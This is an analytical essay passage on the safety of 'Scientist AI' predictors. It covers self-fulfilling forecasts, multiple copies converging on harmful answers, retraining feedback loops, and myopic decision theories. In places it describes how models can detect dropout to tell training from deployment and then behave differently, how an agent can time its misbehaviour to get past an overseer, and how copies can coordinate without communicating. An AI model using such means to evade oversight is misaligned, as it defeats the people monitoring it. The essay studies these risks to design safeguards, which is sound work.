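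These agents treat their own actions as evidence of what similar agents will do, so an agent that expects to cooperate raises its estimate that the others will cooperate too. When the agents are in fact similar, this makes their predictions more accurate on average than those of agents that leave themselves out of the model. It also changes their behavior, because they may choose an action for what it implies about others as well as for what it causes.

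The Scientist AI design rules out that kind of inference because it treats each release as set from outside. This makes predictions somewhat less accurate when other AI systems reason in similar ways, but it lets the guardrail measure only what the release would cause. The Predictor can still represent itself as one system among many. The theory of Meulemans and colleagues does not show that a predictor without goals needs to do more than this to forecast the effects of a given release.

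### What language models can detect about themselves

A trained network could learn to recognize itself even if its design doesn't include self-recognition. Nobody has tested a Predictor for this, but researchers have tested language models for several related abilities.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of whether models recognise their own outputs. The experimenters inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant it. Models often apologised and called the word a mistake. They did so less often when the experimenters had also planted the word's internal representation in the model's earlier processing. The drop was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models also showed one. These models therefore seem to judge what they meant partly from their earlier internal states, not just from the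 text.

In another experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and measured how strongly the network represented aquariums. They caution that controlling a representation in this way may not require awareness of internal states.

A Predictor that keeps no memory can't compare an earlier release with the internal state that produced it. If the scaffold puts the release into a later query, the Predictor has only the text. It might still recognise the text as its own from the style, but a bare number such as 0.05 contains few stylistic clues.

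In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) made changes closer to the network's workings and tested whether models could recognize them. Bengio and several other Scientist AI researchers are co-authors. The changes were to *activations*, the numbers that a network passes between its layers. *Dropout* sets a random share of them to zero and scales up the rest, and some developers use it during training to make a network more robust. *Gaussian noise* adds a random amount to each number.

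The experiments covered eight open models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters. In the easiest task, a model read two sentences, had its activations disturbed on one of them, and had to say which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. With no disturbance, most did no better than chance.

Fornasiere and colleagues also checked whether the disturbance simply drew models towards the affected sentence whatever the question was. They asked easy questions about the content instead, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the correct answer only half the time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 50%. The models stayed above 95% over a range of disturbance strengths.

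Models also did fairly well when given a single sentence with nothing to compare it to. When the activations were undisturbed, each model reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time. At the strongest setting that left ordinary comprehension intact, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did less well.

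Naming the disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B said "dropout" almost regardless of what had happened, so it was right in 95.8% of dropout cases at the weakest setting and 99% at the strongest, but in only 4.4% and 14.5% of noise cases. Weighting the two kinds equally, its overall accuracy rose from 50.1% to 56.8%, a small gain over guessing. It did better when the choices were "masking" and "jitter", correctly identifying noise as jitter in up to 86.7% of cases. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern, so the model seems to connect the disturbances with the meanings of the words. Only one other model, Qwen3.8-27B, showed this connection without examples.

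According to the models' technical documentation, none of them was trained with either disturbance. The ability to identify the disturbed sentence also appears early. Olmo3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, was already above chance after learning to predict text and passed 95% in every later stage.

This is relevant to a Scientist AI, which would skip the later stages, where developers train a model to give answers people prefer. Other kinds of self-detection may depend on those stages. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), which reviews work on models that report their own states, cites a finding by Macar and colleagues that preference training on unrelated data can enable a model to detect when someone has shifted its activations towards a particular concept. A Scientist AI might not acquire that ability, but the Olmo result suggests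 that learning to predict is enough for a network to detect simpler disturbances.

A network can also contain information about its state that it does not report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), experimenters injected internal patterns associated with pain, sadness or fear into Llama and Qwen models while keeping the text the same. The models named the injected state in 0% of trials, although a simple classifier could identify it from their activations. After being trained to report it, they were right on all 40 tasks held out of training. So if a Predictor answered no when asked whether it knew it was being tested, that would be weak evidence that it didn't know. Testers would also have to examine its activations.

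Fornasiere and colleagues mainly worry about what they call *training awareness*. Developers who use dropout usually switch it off when training ends, so a model that can detect dropout can tell whether it is in training. It could then give the answers its developers expect during training and different ones afterwards. They cite Anthropic's report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Those models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. A Scientist AI would have no such reward, and the experiments don't show that a network would use this information for a purpose its training never rewarded.

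The information could cause trouble even if the Predictor had no purpose in using it. In the formal argument, the Predictor's answer depends only on the query. If dropout changes the answer, the network's internal condition is acting as an extra input. Suppose a Predictor correctly put the chance of some harm at 0.30 with dropout on but gave 0.02 with it off. Developers who measured its errors only with dropout on would think it was accurate, and the guardrail would then use the 0.02. Developers could easily prevent this by training without dropout or by measuring the errors again with it off.

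Other clues are harder to remove because they are in the questions. If 1% of training questions and 90% of users' questions mention a date after the dataset closed, such a date makes the odds that a question comes from a user 90 times higher. Developers could correct this by training on more questions with future dates, which the Predictor has to learn to answer anyway. But they would have to do the same for every other feature that distinguishes users' questions from training questions, and a capable network may detect features that nobody thought to check.

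## Other copies and earlier versions in the imagined world

A successful Scientist AI would run as many copies, and a newspaper, a regulator and a pension fund might all ask it about the same bank on the same day. Removing only one answer from the imagined world would then leave most of the system's influence in place.

Other copies of the AI may be giving the same answer to other people. The copy answering this question may also be answering related ones, such as whether the bank's largest borrower will default. An earlier version's forecast may still be on news sites. A rival company's system, trained on much the same records, may have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

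The 2026 requirement on interventions sets a single release, and the guardrail keeps the rule for all other queries unchanged. Bengio and colleagues label each release with the query and the number of records in the dataset. An earlier version's releases are therefore separate variables, and setting today's release doesn't change them. The label doesn't include which copy gave the answer, so if 50 copies receive the same query word for word, the notation has only one release for all of them. If each query includes a few details about a different client, there are 50 releases, and setting one doesn't change the other 49.

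### Fifty advisers and one bank

Suppose 50 financial advisers each consult a copy about the same bank and add some details about their own clients. If a copy puts the bank's chance of failing at 25% or higher (an alarm), that adviser's clients withdraw their money. Otherwise they do nothing. The bank's chance of failing is 10% if nobody withdraws, and it rises by 0.4 percentage points for each adviser whose clients withdraw. The copies run the same network on nearly the same query, so they all give the same answer.

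| What changes | What the other copies do | Chance of failure without the alarm | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy's answer | Give no alarm | 10% | 10.4% | 0.4 points |
| One copy's answer | Give the alarm | 29.6% | 30% | 0.4 points |
| The rule that all 50 follow | Change with it | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

One alarm adds between 0.02 and 0.04 to the log-odds of failure, well below a guardrail threshold of 1. All 50 alarms together add 1.35, which is over the threshold, but each guardrail would correctly estimate the effect of its own copy's alarm and let it through.

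The 0.4-point figure counts only what one release causes. Setting a release from outside cuts its connection to whatever would normally have produced it, including the network that produces the other 49 answers. If an engineer typed 0.30 into one machine by hand, the other machines wouldn't change, and 0.4 points would be the right figure. In normal use, however, the number comes from a computation that all the copies share, so if one copy raises an alarm, they all do.

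Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* opens with a similar puzzle about voting. A candidate called Kang loses by 50,220 votes to 50,833. One more vote for Kang would not have changed the result, so a supporter who considers only the effect of their own vote sees no reason to vote. But if 614 supporters stayed at home because of this reasoning, their votes would have won Kang the election.

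The right figure depends on the decision. An adviser deciding whether to pass on one forecast needs the 0.4. The developers need the 20, because they write the rule that every copy follows. They can get it from a causal model, without an unusual decision theory, because the shared network and scaffold are a common cause of all 50 answers and a causal model can represent a change to a common cause.

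A_safe, the limit on a whole series of releases, comes closer to this. It would count all 20 points if the series included every copy's releases. But the scaffold can't check A_safe before each release, because A_safe depends on the exact posterior.

### When each copy sees only one possible answer

The copies also affect the search for a self-consistent answer. If all 50 answers change together, two answers are self-consistent. When every copy releases 0.10, nobody withdraws and the chance of failure is 0.10. When every copy releases 0.30, everyone withdraws and the chance of failure is 0.30. A scaffold with this information could use its audited criteria to choose the less harmful answer.

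A scaffold that varies only its own release will find just one answer that comes true. If it predicts that the other copies will not give the alarm, an alarm from its own copy would raise the chance of failure only to 0.104, so that answer is 0.10. If it predicts that they will give the alarm, the answer is 0.30. The criterion about harm is never used, because in both cases there is only one answer available.

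The outcome then depends on how likely the Predictor estimates the other copies are to give the alarm. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to the other 49 all giving the alarm and a 20% chance to none giving it. If it gives the alarm itself, it estimates the bank's chance of failing at 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 0.26. That is high enough to count as an alarm, so 0.26 is self-consistent by the Predictor's own estimates. The other copies make the same calculation, so all 50 release 0.26 and the bank's chance of failing rises to 0.30. If the Predictor had assigned a 50% chance to the other alarms, every copy would have released about 0.20, nobody would have withdrawn, and the bank's chance of failing would have stayed at 0.10.

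The harm in this example doesn't require a hidden goal. The Predictor has an honest but poorly informed belief about 49 other machines, and those machines all share it.

### Agreement without communication

Leaving each system out of its own imagined world doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts when there are several systems. Suppose one system forecasts whether bank A will fail and another forecasts whether bank B will. A forecast of 0.60 for either bank causes alarm that raises the other bank's chance of failing from 0.10 to 0.60. Each system imagines a world without its own forecasts but with the other system's. If each expects the other to publish 0.10, both publish 0.10, and if each expects 0.60, both publish 0.60. Either pair of forecasts is self-fulfilling, even though neither system took its own influence into account or preferred one outcome to the other.

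To steer deliberately towards a particular outcome, the copies would need to prefer that outcome and know that other copies exist and reason as they do. Each copy would also have to treat its own choice as settling what the others choose. They wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could work out the same plan separately.

Suppose each copy chooses its answer to minimise its expected squared error, and all 50 currently answer 0.30, which gives an expected error of 0.21. If one copy alone switches to 0.10, its expected error rises to about 0.25, because the other alarms keep the chance of failure at 29.6%. A copy that counts only its causal effects therefore stays at 0.30. A copy that expects the others to switch if it does will change its answer, because its expected error would fall to 0.09. This happens to help the bank, but copies that preferred the bank to fail could coordinate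 on the alarm in the same way.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictive model could make self-fulfilling predictions even in an imagined world that doesn't contain it, because that world may contain other models trained in similar ways. The model might infer that its prediction will resemble theirs, and choose one that would come true because they all made it. The researchers add that even a model that doesn't optimize for long-run outcomes could do this if it was unsure which of several predictors it was.

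That uncertainty also weakens myopia, a common safeguard. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, describes myopic agents as ones that care only about the present step. A myopic agent that imitates a person will never imitate badly now to make its later imitations easier. But copies that answer at the same moment can coordinate without sacrificing anything now for a later gain, so myopia doesn't stop them.

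Bengio and colleagues mention the Predictor's lack of memory as a further protection, because some harmful strategies need a record of earlier queries. This strategy doesn't need one, and a system without memory is easier for its copies to predict because its answer depends only on the query. Consequence-invariant training matters more here, since it is meant to keep the Predictor from forming a preference about outcomes. If it succeeds, the copies have no reason to steer towards any outcome, but they can still reach the wrong self-consistent answer by accident, as the 50 advisers' copies did.

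### Several Oracles with separate erasures

Armstrong and O'Rorke's erasure design has the same problem when more than one developer uses it. Suppose 50 developers each run an Oracle that answers questions about the bank, and each uses its own random draw to erase 1% of its answers. When one developer's answer is erased, about 48 or 49 of the others still reach the public, so the other Oracles have influenced the outcome that the scorer observes. The chance that the other 49 answers are all erased too is 1 in 10^98.

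If the 50 Oracles give similar answers, erasure no longer separates the score from the effects of those answers. The average penalty on an accurate erased answer is about 0.09 if the published answers are calm and 0.21 if they are alarming. One Oracle can't change this by itself, but each Oracle learns from outcomes that the others helped to cause. Over time they could learn to make manipulative predictions together, even though none of them trains on an answer that people read.

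A shared draw that erased all 50 answers at once would restore the original argument, but the developers and any competitor whose Oracle answers similar questions would have to agree on it.

Another suggestion is to build Oracles that consider only what their own answers cause. Two such Oracles wouldn't cooperate without communicating, because neither would treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. But a developer can, at best, guarantee only that its own Oracle works this way. A developer who controlled all the Oracles could use the shared draw instead.

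### Ignoring one's effect on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a more drastic rule, "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT). An ordinary causal decision-maker considers all the effects of an action. An LCDT agent first finds every path from its action to another agent's decision, counting its own future self as another agent, and cuts the last link in each path. It then assumes that these agents act on some fixed expectation of what it will do, whatever it actually does.

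In the adviser example, the clients are agents who decide whether to withdraw. A copy that followed LCDT would assume its answer had zero effect on the bank, compared with 0.4 points under ordinary causal reasoning and 20 points if it counted all the copies together. It would have no reason to manipulate the clients, because it would assume it couldn't.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception during training. In one of its test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in use, where nobody is. If it misbehaves in training, it gains 1 point and the run ends. If it behaves well, it moves on and can gain 4 points by misbehaving in use. With one stage of training and one of use, an agent that misbehaves with probability p gains 5p − 4p² on average, so it does best with p = 5/8 and gets past the overseer three times in eight. An LCDT agent ignores anything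 that depends on the overseer's reaction. It counts only the 4 points, so it always misbehaves and the overseer catches it in training.

The most obvious drawback is that an LCDT agent can't get things done through people. It wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it would assume that asking makes no difference. The post accepts this limitation and suggests using such agents mainly to simulate other systems. It also acknowledges that the rule works only if the agent's world model marks which parts of the world are agents. If the model represented a depositor as a collection of nerve cells, with no part marked as an agent, the rule would cut no causal links and the agent could manipulate the depositor freely.

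One commenter objected with the example of an LCDT agent that can either greet a man flying a kite or burn his kite. The agent must assume that burning the kite won't affect what the man does next, so it could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that he is still flying it. Hubinger was willing to accept this, because the contradiction appears only when the agent is choosing an action and doesn't affect how it learns about the world. The commenter replied that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would assume that its future self would carry on as before.

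The same commenter pointed out that an agent can leave someone's decision alone and still change what the decision does. If it swaps the wiring of two buttons, a person who presses A gets the result of B. The rule cuts only the agent's link to the person, so its link to the buttons remains. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so overseers could catch it in training.

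A guardrail couldn't rely on a world model with these links cut, because it would estimate that no forecast affects depositors and would release every forecast. *LCDT* avoids this problem by applying the cuts only when the agent chooses an action, so the agent can keep an accurate model for everything else. But a Scientist AI's Predictor isn't supposed to choose its answers for their effects, so the rule would matter only if training had failed and produced a Predictor that did. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictive model learns, and they aren't sure that a decision theory is the right way to describe what a predictor does.

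### Removing more than one answer

The alternative is to remove more from the imagined world. A user could ask what would happen if no copy of the system answered, but would then have to say what counts as a copy. Suppose 30 of the 50 advisers use the current version and 20 use last year's, which happens to give the same answer. Removing only the current version would leave 8 percentage points of influence, so the imagined bank would have an 18% chance of failing instead of 10%. Many other cases are borderline, such as a compressed version of the network, or the same network with a different scaffold.

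Removing every copy also leaves 50 advisers who want an answer. They might turn to another system, or someone might build a replacement. The Predictor would then have to predict the replacement's answer. If the replacement also imagined a world without itself, its answer would depend on a further replacement, and so on. The user can avoid this chain by assuming that the systems exist but nobody reads their answers. However, this again raises the question of how clients would interpret the silence, which is the problem of choosing a null action.

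Removing every similar system is even harder, because similarity is a matter of degree and depends on the question. Two systems might give the same answers about nearly every bank but different answers about outbreaks. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI. Their condition for avoiding predictions of hostile AI systems is less strict, because it allows harmless ones to remain. They consider several events that would make powerful AI unlikely, including a natural disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a collapse in AI investment, and a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive.

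Such worlds are a poor setting for the bank question. An adviser could learn very little from depositors who had just lived through a nuclear war about whether to leave money in the bank next month. Even a collapse in AI investment, a milder assumption, could bankrupt some of the bank's borrowers and so change the probability the user is asking about.

The less likely the disaster is, the more readily a language model would explain reports of it as fakes made by a hostile AI. It might explain people ignoring a powerful predictor in the same way. A Scientist AI can take the disaster as a stated fact, but the imagined economy would still differ just as much from the real one.

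The user could instead ask about a date before any similar system existed. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model must then rule out its own presence in the past, or its answer might still allow for its own influence. The date of the first similar system can also shift, because if the user changes something about the past, someone in the imagined history might build such a system sooner. Excluding older related systems pushes the date back further, to a time when the bank had different loans and depositors.

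A less drastic option would be to set all the copies' answers together without removing anything, so that the imagined world differs from the real one only in those answers. The scaffold could query the Predictor for how likely the bank is to fail if all 50 copies release 0.30, and compare this with how likely it is to fail if all 50 refuse. The rise of 1.35 would exceed a threshold of 1, so the guardrail would block the alarm. The Predictor would have to learn to answer queries that set several releases at once, which the 2026 requirement doesn't mention. The scaffold would also need a list of the other copies and the questions they receive.

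A company could probably keep such a list for its own copies, but not for its rivals' systems. The Predictor can forecast what a rival will publish, as it would for a ratings agency. If the rival reads the company's forecast and follows it, the Predictor can count that as an effect of the release. But it would miss agreement that comes only from similar training. This omission may not matter for a decision about one system if no one at either company can change both, but it matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to allow such systems at all.

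### A guarantee for one Predictor

Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave open whether its safety properties still hold when several Scientist AI Predictors interact.

Copies of one trained network may count as a single Predictor here. The theorem's criterion is what a Predictor's guarded system releases, and the notation doesn't distinguish between copies. On this reading, the 50 advisers' copies would together have to stay within A_safe. But the theorem assumes a single guarded policy. If each of 50 firms chose its own guardrail threshold and definition of harm, there would be 50 policies, and the theorem doesn't cover their combined effect.

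Separately trained Predictors are clearly outside the guarantee, though part of the argument would carry over. If the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million, and ten companies each train one, the chance that any of the ten is dangerous on its own is at most ten in a million. But Predictors that are each acceptable alone can do too much harm together. Suppose A_safe is 0.70, the bank has a 10% chance of failing if two systems both stay silent, and each system adds 0.6 to the log-odds of failure. Each system passes when judged separately, because 0.6 is below 0.70. If their effects add up, the total is 1.2 and the bank's chance of failing is about 27%.

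In the 2025 paper, a Scientist AI serves as a guardrail for other AI systems, including other instances of itself. In the 2026 design, the Predictor that produces a forecast also estimates the harm from releasing it. Suppose a Predictor badly underestimates the danger of panic in 1% of cases. If a guard made mistakes at the same rate but independently, both would miss the danger in only 1 in 10,000 cases. If the guard ran the same network, both could miss it in 1 in 100, because the guard would tend to be wrong in the same cases as the Predictor. Asking the guard about harm rather than about the bank might expose some of these errors, but both answers would draw on the same beliefs about how depositors behave.

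## Released predictions in later training data

Earlier versions of a Scientist AI affect later ones, just as copies running at the same time affect one another. A Predictor goes out of date, so its developers will want to train new ones. By then, the records of bank failures and outbreaks in the training data will include events that earlier forecasts helped to cause.

Bengio and colleagues require each training run to use a fixed dataset that excludes anything the new Predictor's own answers bring about. If people later observe those effects, they may add them to a larger dataset as ordinary observations, and the next version may train on them. If a bank fails after version 1 publishes an alarming forecast, for example, the failure would then appear in version 2's data in the same form as a bank failure from before any Scientist AI existed.

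### Earlier effects become part of the past

In the formal model, a release can't have caused any of the records that its own Predictor trained on. Suppose version 1 trained on 1,000 records and version 2 on 1,500. Version 1's releases may have caused any of the last 500 records, but version 2's releases can't have caused any of the 1,500.

For version 2, the earlier releases that could have caused those 500 records are past variables. A consequence shuffle must leave past variables unchanged, so the symmetry never compares the world that version 1 produced with another it might have produced. The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant therefore holds for version 2 whatever version 1 did. Every version in a long series can satisfy the definition exactly while the series as a whole still changes the world in ways that nobody chose.

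Bengio and colleagues address a related worry, that a Predictor might try to manipulate the data its successors will learn from. They point out that the current run trains on a fixed dataset, so it can't reward such manipulation. This is a good reply to the worry about deliberate manipulation, but forecasts can also shape later data without anyone or anything intending it.

### How retraining can settle an outcome

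Suppose each version publishes the failure rate that its predecessor's forecasts produced. In the bank example, a published forecast of q gives a failure rate of f(q), so if one version publishes q, the next publishes f(q). Version 1 has no predecessor, so it learns from the records of an old financial crisis. Those records cover only 20 similar banks, of which either 9 or 11 failed.

| Version | Forecast if 9 banks failed | Forecast if 11 banks failed |
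|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Two extra failures in an old crisis therefore determine whether 5% or 95% of such banks fail from then on. No training run rewarded a version for either outcome. A forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, but retraining moves later forecasts away from it because any gap from 0.5 grows by half with each new version.

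This would not have happened if version 1 had learned from ordinary years without forecasts. That version would have published 0.10, and every later version would have published 0.05.

In the outbreak example, retraining never settles on a stable forecast. Version 1 forecasts 0.8, people take precautions, and the rate falls to 0.2. Version 2 forecasts 0.2, people stop taking precautions, and the rate returns to 0.8, so every version is wrong by 0.6.

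These calculations assume that each version uses only the latest results. Under the rule of Bengio and colleagues, the larger dataset also keeps the old records, which slows the loop. Suppose each version adds an equal number of records and publishes the failure rate over all records so far. The series that starts at 0.45 then takes 63 versions, not six, to fall below 0.2. The outbreak forecasts end up near 0.5. Every second version forecasts exactly 0.5 and prompts precautions, while the versions in between forecast slightly less and prompt none.

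### When retraining converges

Developers commonly respond to changing data by retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which set out the mathematical framework, gives conditions under which repeated retraining approaches a single stable model. The penalty for errors must be smooth and curve upwards like a bowl, and a small change in the model must not have an outsized effect on the data. Each retraining then shrinks the remaining gap to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion.

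*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the limit on the size of the effect as the ratio of the penalty's curvature to its smoothness. For a single probability scored by squared error, this ratio is 1, so adding one percentage point to the forecast must change the true chance by less than one point. The bank example breaks this condition between 0.2 and 0.8, where each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 1.5 points. The other bank discussed earlier, whose chance of failing is 0.225 + 0.25q, satisfies it. Starting from 0.5, its successive forecasts are 0.35, 0.31 and 0.30.

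*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated small updates to a model can also fail to converge when the effect of its predictions on later data reaches the same limit.

A stable forecast isn't always accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the one with the highest expected error. For example, suppose a bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the published forecast. Repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5 from any starting point, with an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Publishing a forecast of 1 would raise the chance of failure to 0.9 but cut the expected error to 0.10.

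Retraining moves this bank's forecast to the middle, whereas a process that rewarded accurate releases would push it to 0 or 1. Retraining is therefore not a hidden way of maximising accuracy. The retraining loop can still do harm, and removing rewards for influence won't stop it because the loop doesn't depend on those rewards.

### Recording the forecast as a cause

The loop arises because each version learns how many banks failed without learning why. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical case with the same fault. A model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively, so a hospital that relied on the model to reduce their treatment would have endangered them.

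A Scientist AI can represent the earlier forecast as one of the causes. Version 2 would then learn that 42.5% of banks failed after version 1 published 0.45, which gives it one point on the curve f. Later versions add more points, and with enough of them the Predictor can estimate what would follow from a forecast that nobody has published. The scaffold can then look for self-consistent answers and use its audited criteria, which people can read, to choose between 0.05 and 0.95, so that the choice doesn't depend on two failures in an old crisis.

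Learning the curve this way takes a lot of data. Suppose 1,000 banks receive a forecast of 0.45 and another 1,000 receive 0.425. The expected failure rates are 42.5% and 38.75%, which imply a slope of 1.5. But the standard error of that estimate is about 0.9, so the forecasts could easily appear to have no effect. A recession between the two versions could also change the failure rate, and that change could look like an effect of the forecast.

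A correct causal model is also not enough if the scaffold doesn't use it to find a self-consistent answer. Under one definition in the 2026 paper, the scaffold releases the Predictor's ordinary estimate instead. Suppose version 2 models the curve perfectly but predicts that the scaffold will keep publishing 0.55, as it did with version 1. Version 2's ordinary estimate of the failure rate is then 0.575, the scaffold publishes that, and the published estimate keeps rising.

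The guardrail might interrupt the climb. If a refusal leaves the bank with a 0.40 chance of failing, because depositors expected a number, version 1's forecast raises the log-odds of failure by 0.71, version 2's by 0.86 and version 3's by 1.11. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would block version 3's forecast. The failure rate would then be 0.40, and if version 4 published that figure, the forecasts would start falling towards 0.05. With a threshold of 3, the scaffold would block nothing until version 6, whose forecast of 0.88 makes the failure rate 0.95 and raises the log-odds by 3.35. With a threshold above 3.35, it would never block the climb.

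### The system's own text in the corpus

Forecasts also enter later datasets as text in news reports, research papers and users' posts. This text can mislead a successor model even if the forecasts had no effect on events.

Suppose a bank's balance sheets make the odds 2 to 1 that it is weak. Version 1 of the Scientist AI publishes that estimate, and five newspapers repeat it. If version 2 treated all six statements as separate evidence, each doubling the odds, it would arrive at 128 to 1. The right answer is still 2 to 1, because all six statements come from balance sheets that version 2 already has.

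Text about AI systems can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an overseer. For 2,671 scenarios, other language models had written thousands of training documents describing AIs in similar situations, while the remaining 1,503 had no such documents.

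| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

In the last row, a small amount of model-written text changed behaviour even in scenarios it didn't cover. The evidence that adding text about bad behaviour does harm is weaker, because the increase in such behaviour disappeared in the other scenarios. The error bars show variation across eight ways of wording the prompts, not how much the results would vary if Tice and colleagues trained the models again.

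Some of the effect remained after the models were later trained to behave as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary-text model after assistant training.

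The scenarios tested how a model predicts an AI assistant will act, and a Scientist AI isn't supposed to act as one. LawZero argues that recording text as something a source said removes the incentive to imitate it. Tice and colleagues used ordinary language models, so they didn't test that argument.

A Predictor could still learn from such text how its own system is likely to behave. In the earlier example, the Predictor gave the scaffold an 80% chance of releasing 0.05 and a 10% chance of releasing 0.95, and its ordinary estimate for the bank was 0.185. If years of articles calling the system alarmist changed those chances to 60% and 30%, the estimate would be 0.365. The bank's chance of failing is 0.05 if 0.185 is published, but about 0.30 if 0.365 is published.

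### Choosing designs by how earlier versions fared

Developers also use what they learn from one version to design the next. If they keep the designs whose published forecasts proved most accurate, they may favour designs that made events easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection with *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Ordinary training adjusts each learner to reduce its current error, while the replacement step selects among learners by their results.

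In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other exactly zero at the next step. Doing this made the current prediction somewhat less accurate but later predictions easier. Learners almost never exploited this under ordinary training, but they often did when trained in large populations with frequent selection.

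The other test was a game that each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered a learner's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Training rewarded only the current round, so learners were supposed to defect. They defected under ordinary training, but large populations under selection often learned to cooperate.

This happened even when selection came after every round, which left no time for a cooperative move to benefit the learner before the next selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it already benefits from that earlier move. Developers could make the same mistake if they judge a design by this month's forecasts in a city where it has been publishing forecasts for years.

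They also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps made them accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced more change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The simulation had the articles' effects on readers built in, so it shows that selection can amplify those effects, but not how large they are on real news sites.

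Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a learner's actions went to the next learner in that copy. This brought behaviour close to normal in the two simple tests, although small populations with selection every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work for the news service, where the copies had developed different readerships.

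Selection among Scientist AI designs would probably be weaker than selection in population-based training, which copies a learner's weights. A new Predictor would start from a random network and inherit only the design. Keeping the best of eight designs can make a rare kind of design at most eight times as likely in one round. But this effect could accumulate over repeated rounds, and the safety theorem covers only one training run.

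The rule against rewarding consequences explicitly covers the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions, but not the network size or other design decisions that developers make between training runs. Extending it to those decisions would be awkward, because developers shouldn't ignore a version that caused bank runs. They could respond to such harm by changing the scaffold's published criteria, and compare network designs only on data that the designs' forecasts hadn't affected.

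### Labels, logs and withheld answers

Labelling the system's statements as claims by a named source addresses the problem of repeated text, because version 2 can then infer that version 1's estimate came from balance sheets already in version 2's data. The label also prevents an estimate from being recorded as a fact. If version 1's probability of 0.95 entered the dataset as "the bank is weak", version 2 would have to give that statement a probability of 1, and no later evidence could lower it.

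Released predictions need careful labeling because the design enters program outputs as facts, and a Predictor's answer is a program output. If a Predictor returns 0.95 when asked whether a bank is weak, the fact is that the program returned 0.95, not that the bank is weak. Labels can also get lost, as when a newspaper attributes a forecast to "experts" or a user passes it off as their own. Nor do labels remove a forecast's effect on outcomes. If a bank fails because of a forecast, later data will correctly record that it failed.

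A log of every release, with its date, wording and audience, would let a successor connect each failure to the forecast that preceded it. Storage would be cheap, but many queries would contain confidential information. A log also can't separate the effect of a forecast from the reasons it was released or withheld. If the guardrail refuses mainly when banks are shaky, failures will be more common after refusals than after forecasts, and a successor might wrongly conclude that forecasts protect banks.

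Withholding some answers at random avoids that bias. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining converges under a weaker condition when part of the data doesn't depend on the model. In the bank example, this condition guarantees convergence if more than a third of the data is unaffected, though a smaller share is enough for this particular curve. Suppose each version publishes the overall failure rate from the previous round. That rate includes the banks whose forecasts the scaffold withheld, which failed 10% of the time. Withholding 10% of forecasts moves the tipping point from 0.5 to about 0.61, so a series starting at 0.55 falls. Withholding about 18% removes the alarming outcome.

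The number of extra bank failures depends on how depositors interpret a missing forecast. If the scaffold withholds 20% of forecasts for 1,000 banks, 200 banks go without reassurance. If their chance of failing is 0.10 instead of 0.05, about 10 extra banks fail. If the missing forecasts frighten depositors and the chance is 0.40, about 70 extra banks fail, and the scaffold has to withhold about 27% of forecasts to remove the alarming outcome. Withheld forecasts don't influence the data from those banks, but their absence does. Other forecasts may also influence the data, because depositors can still read about neighbouring banks.

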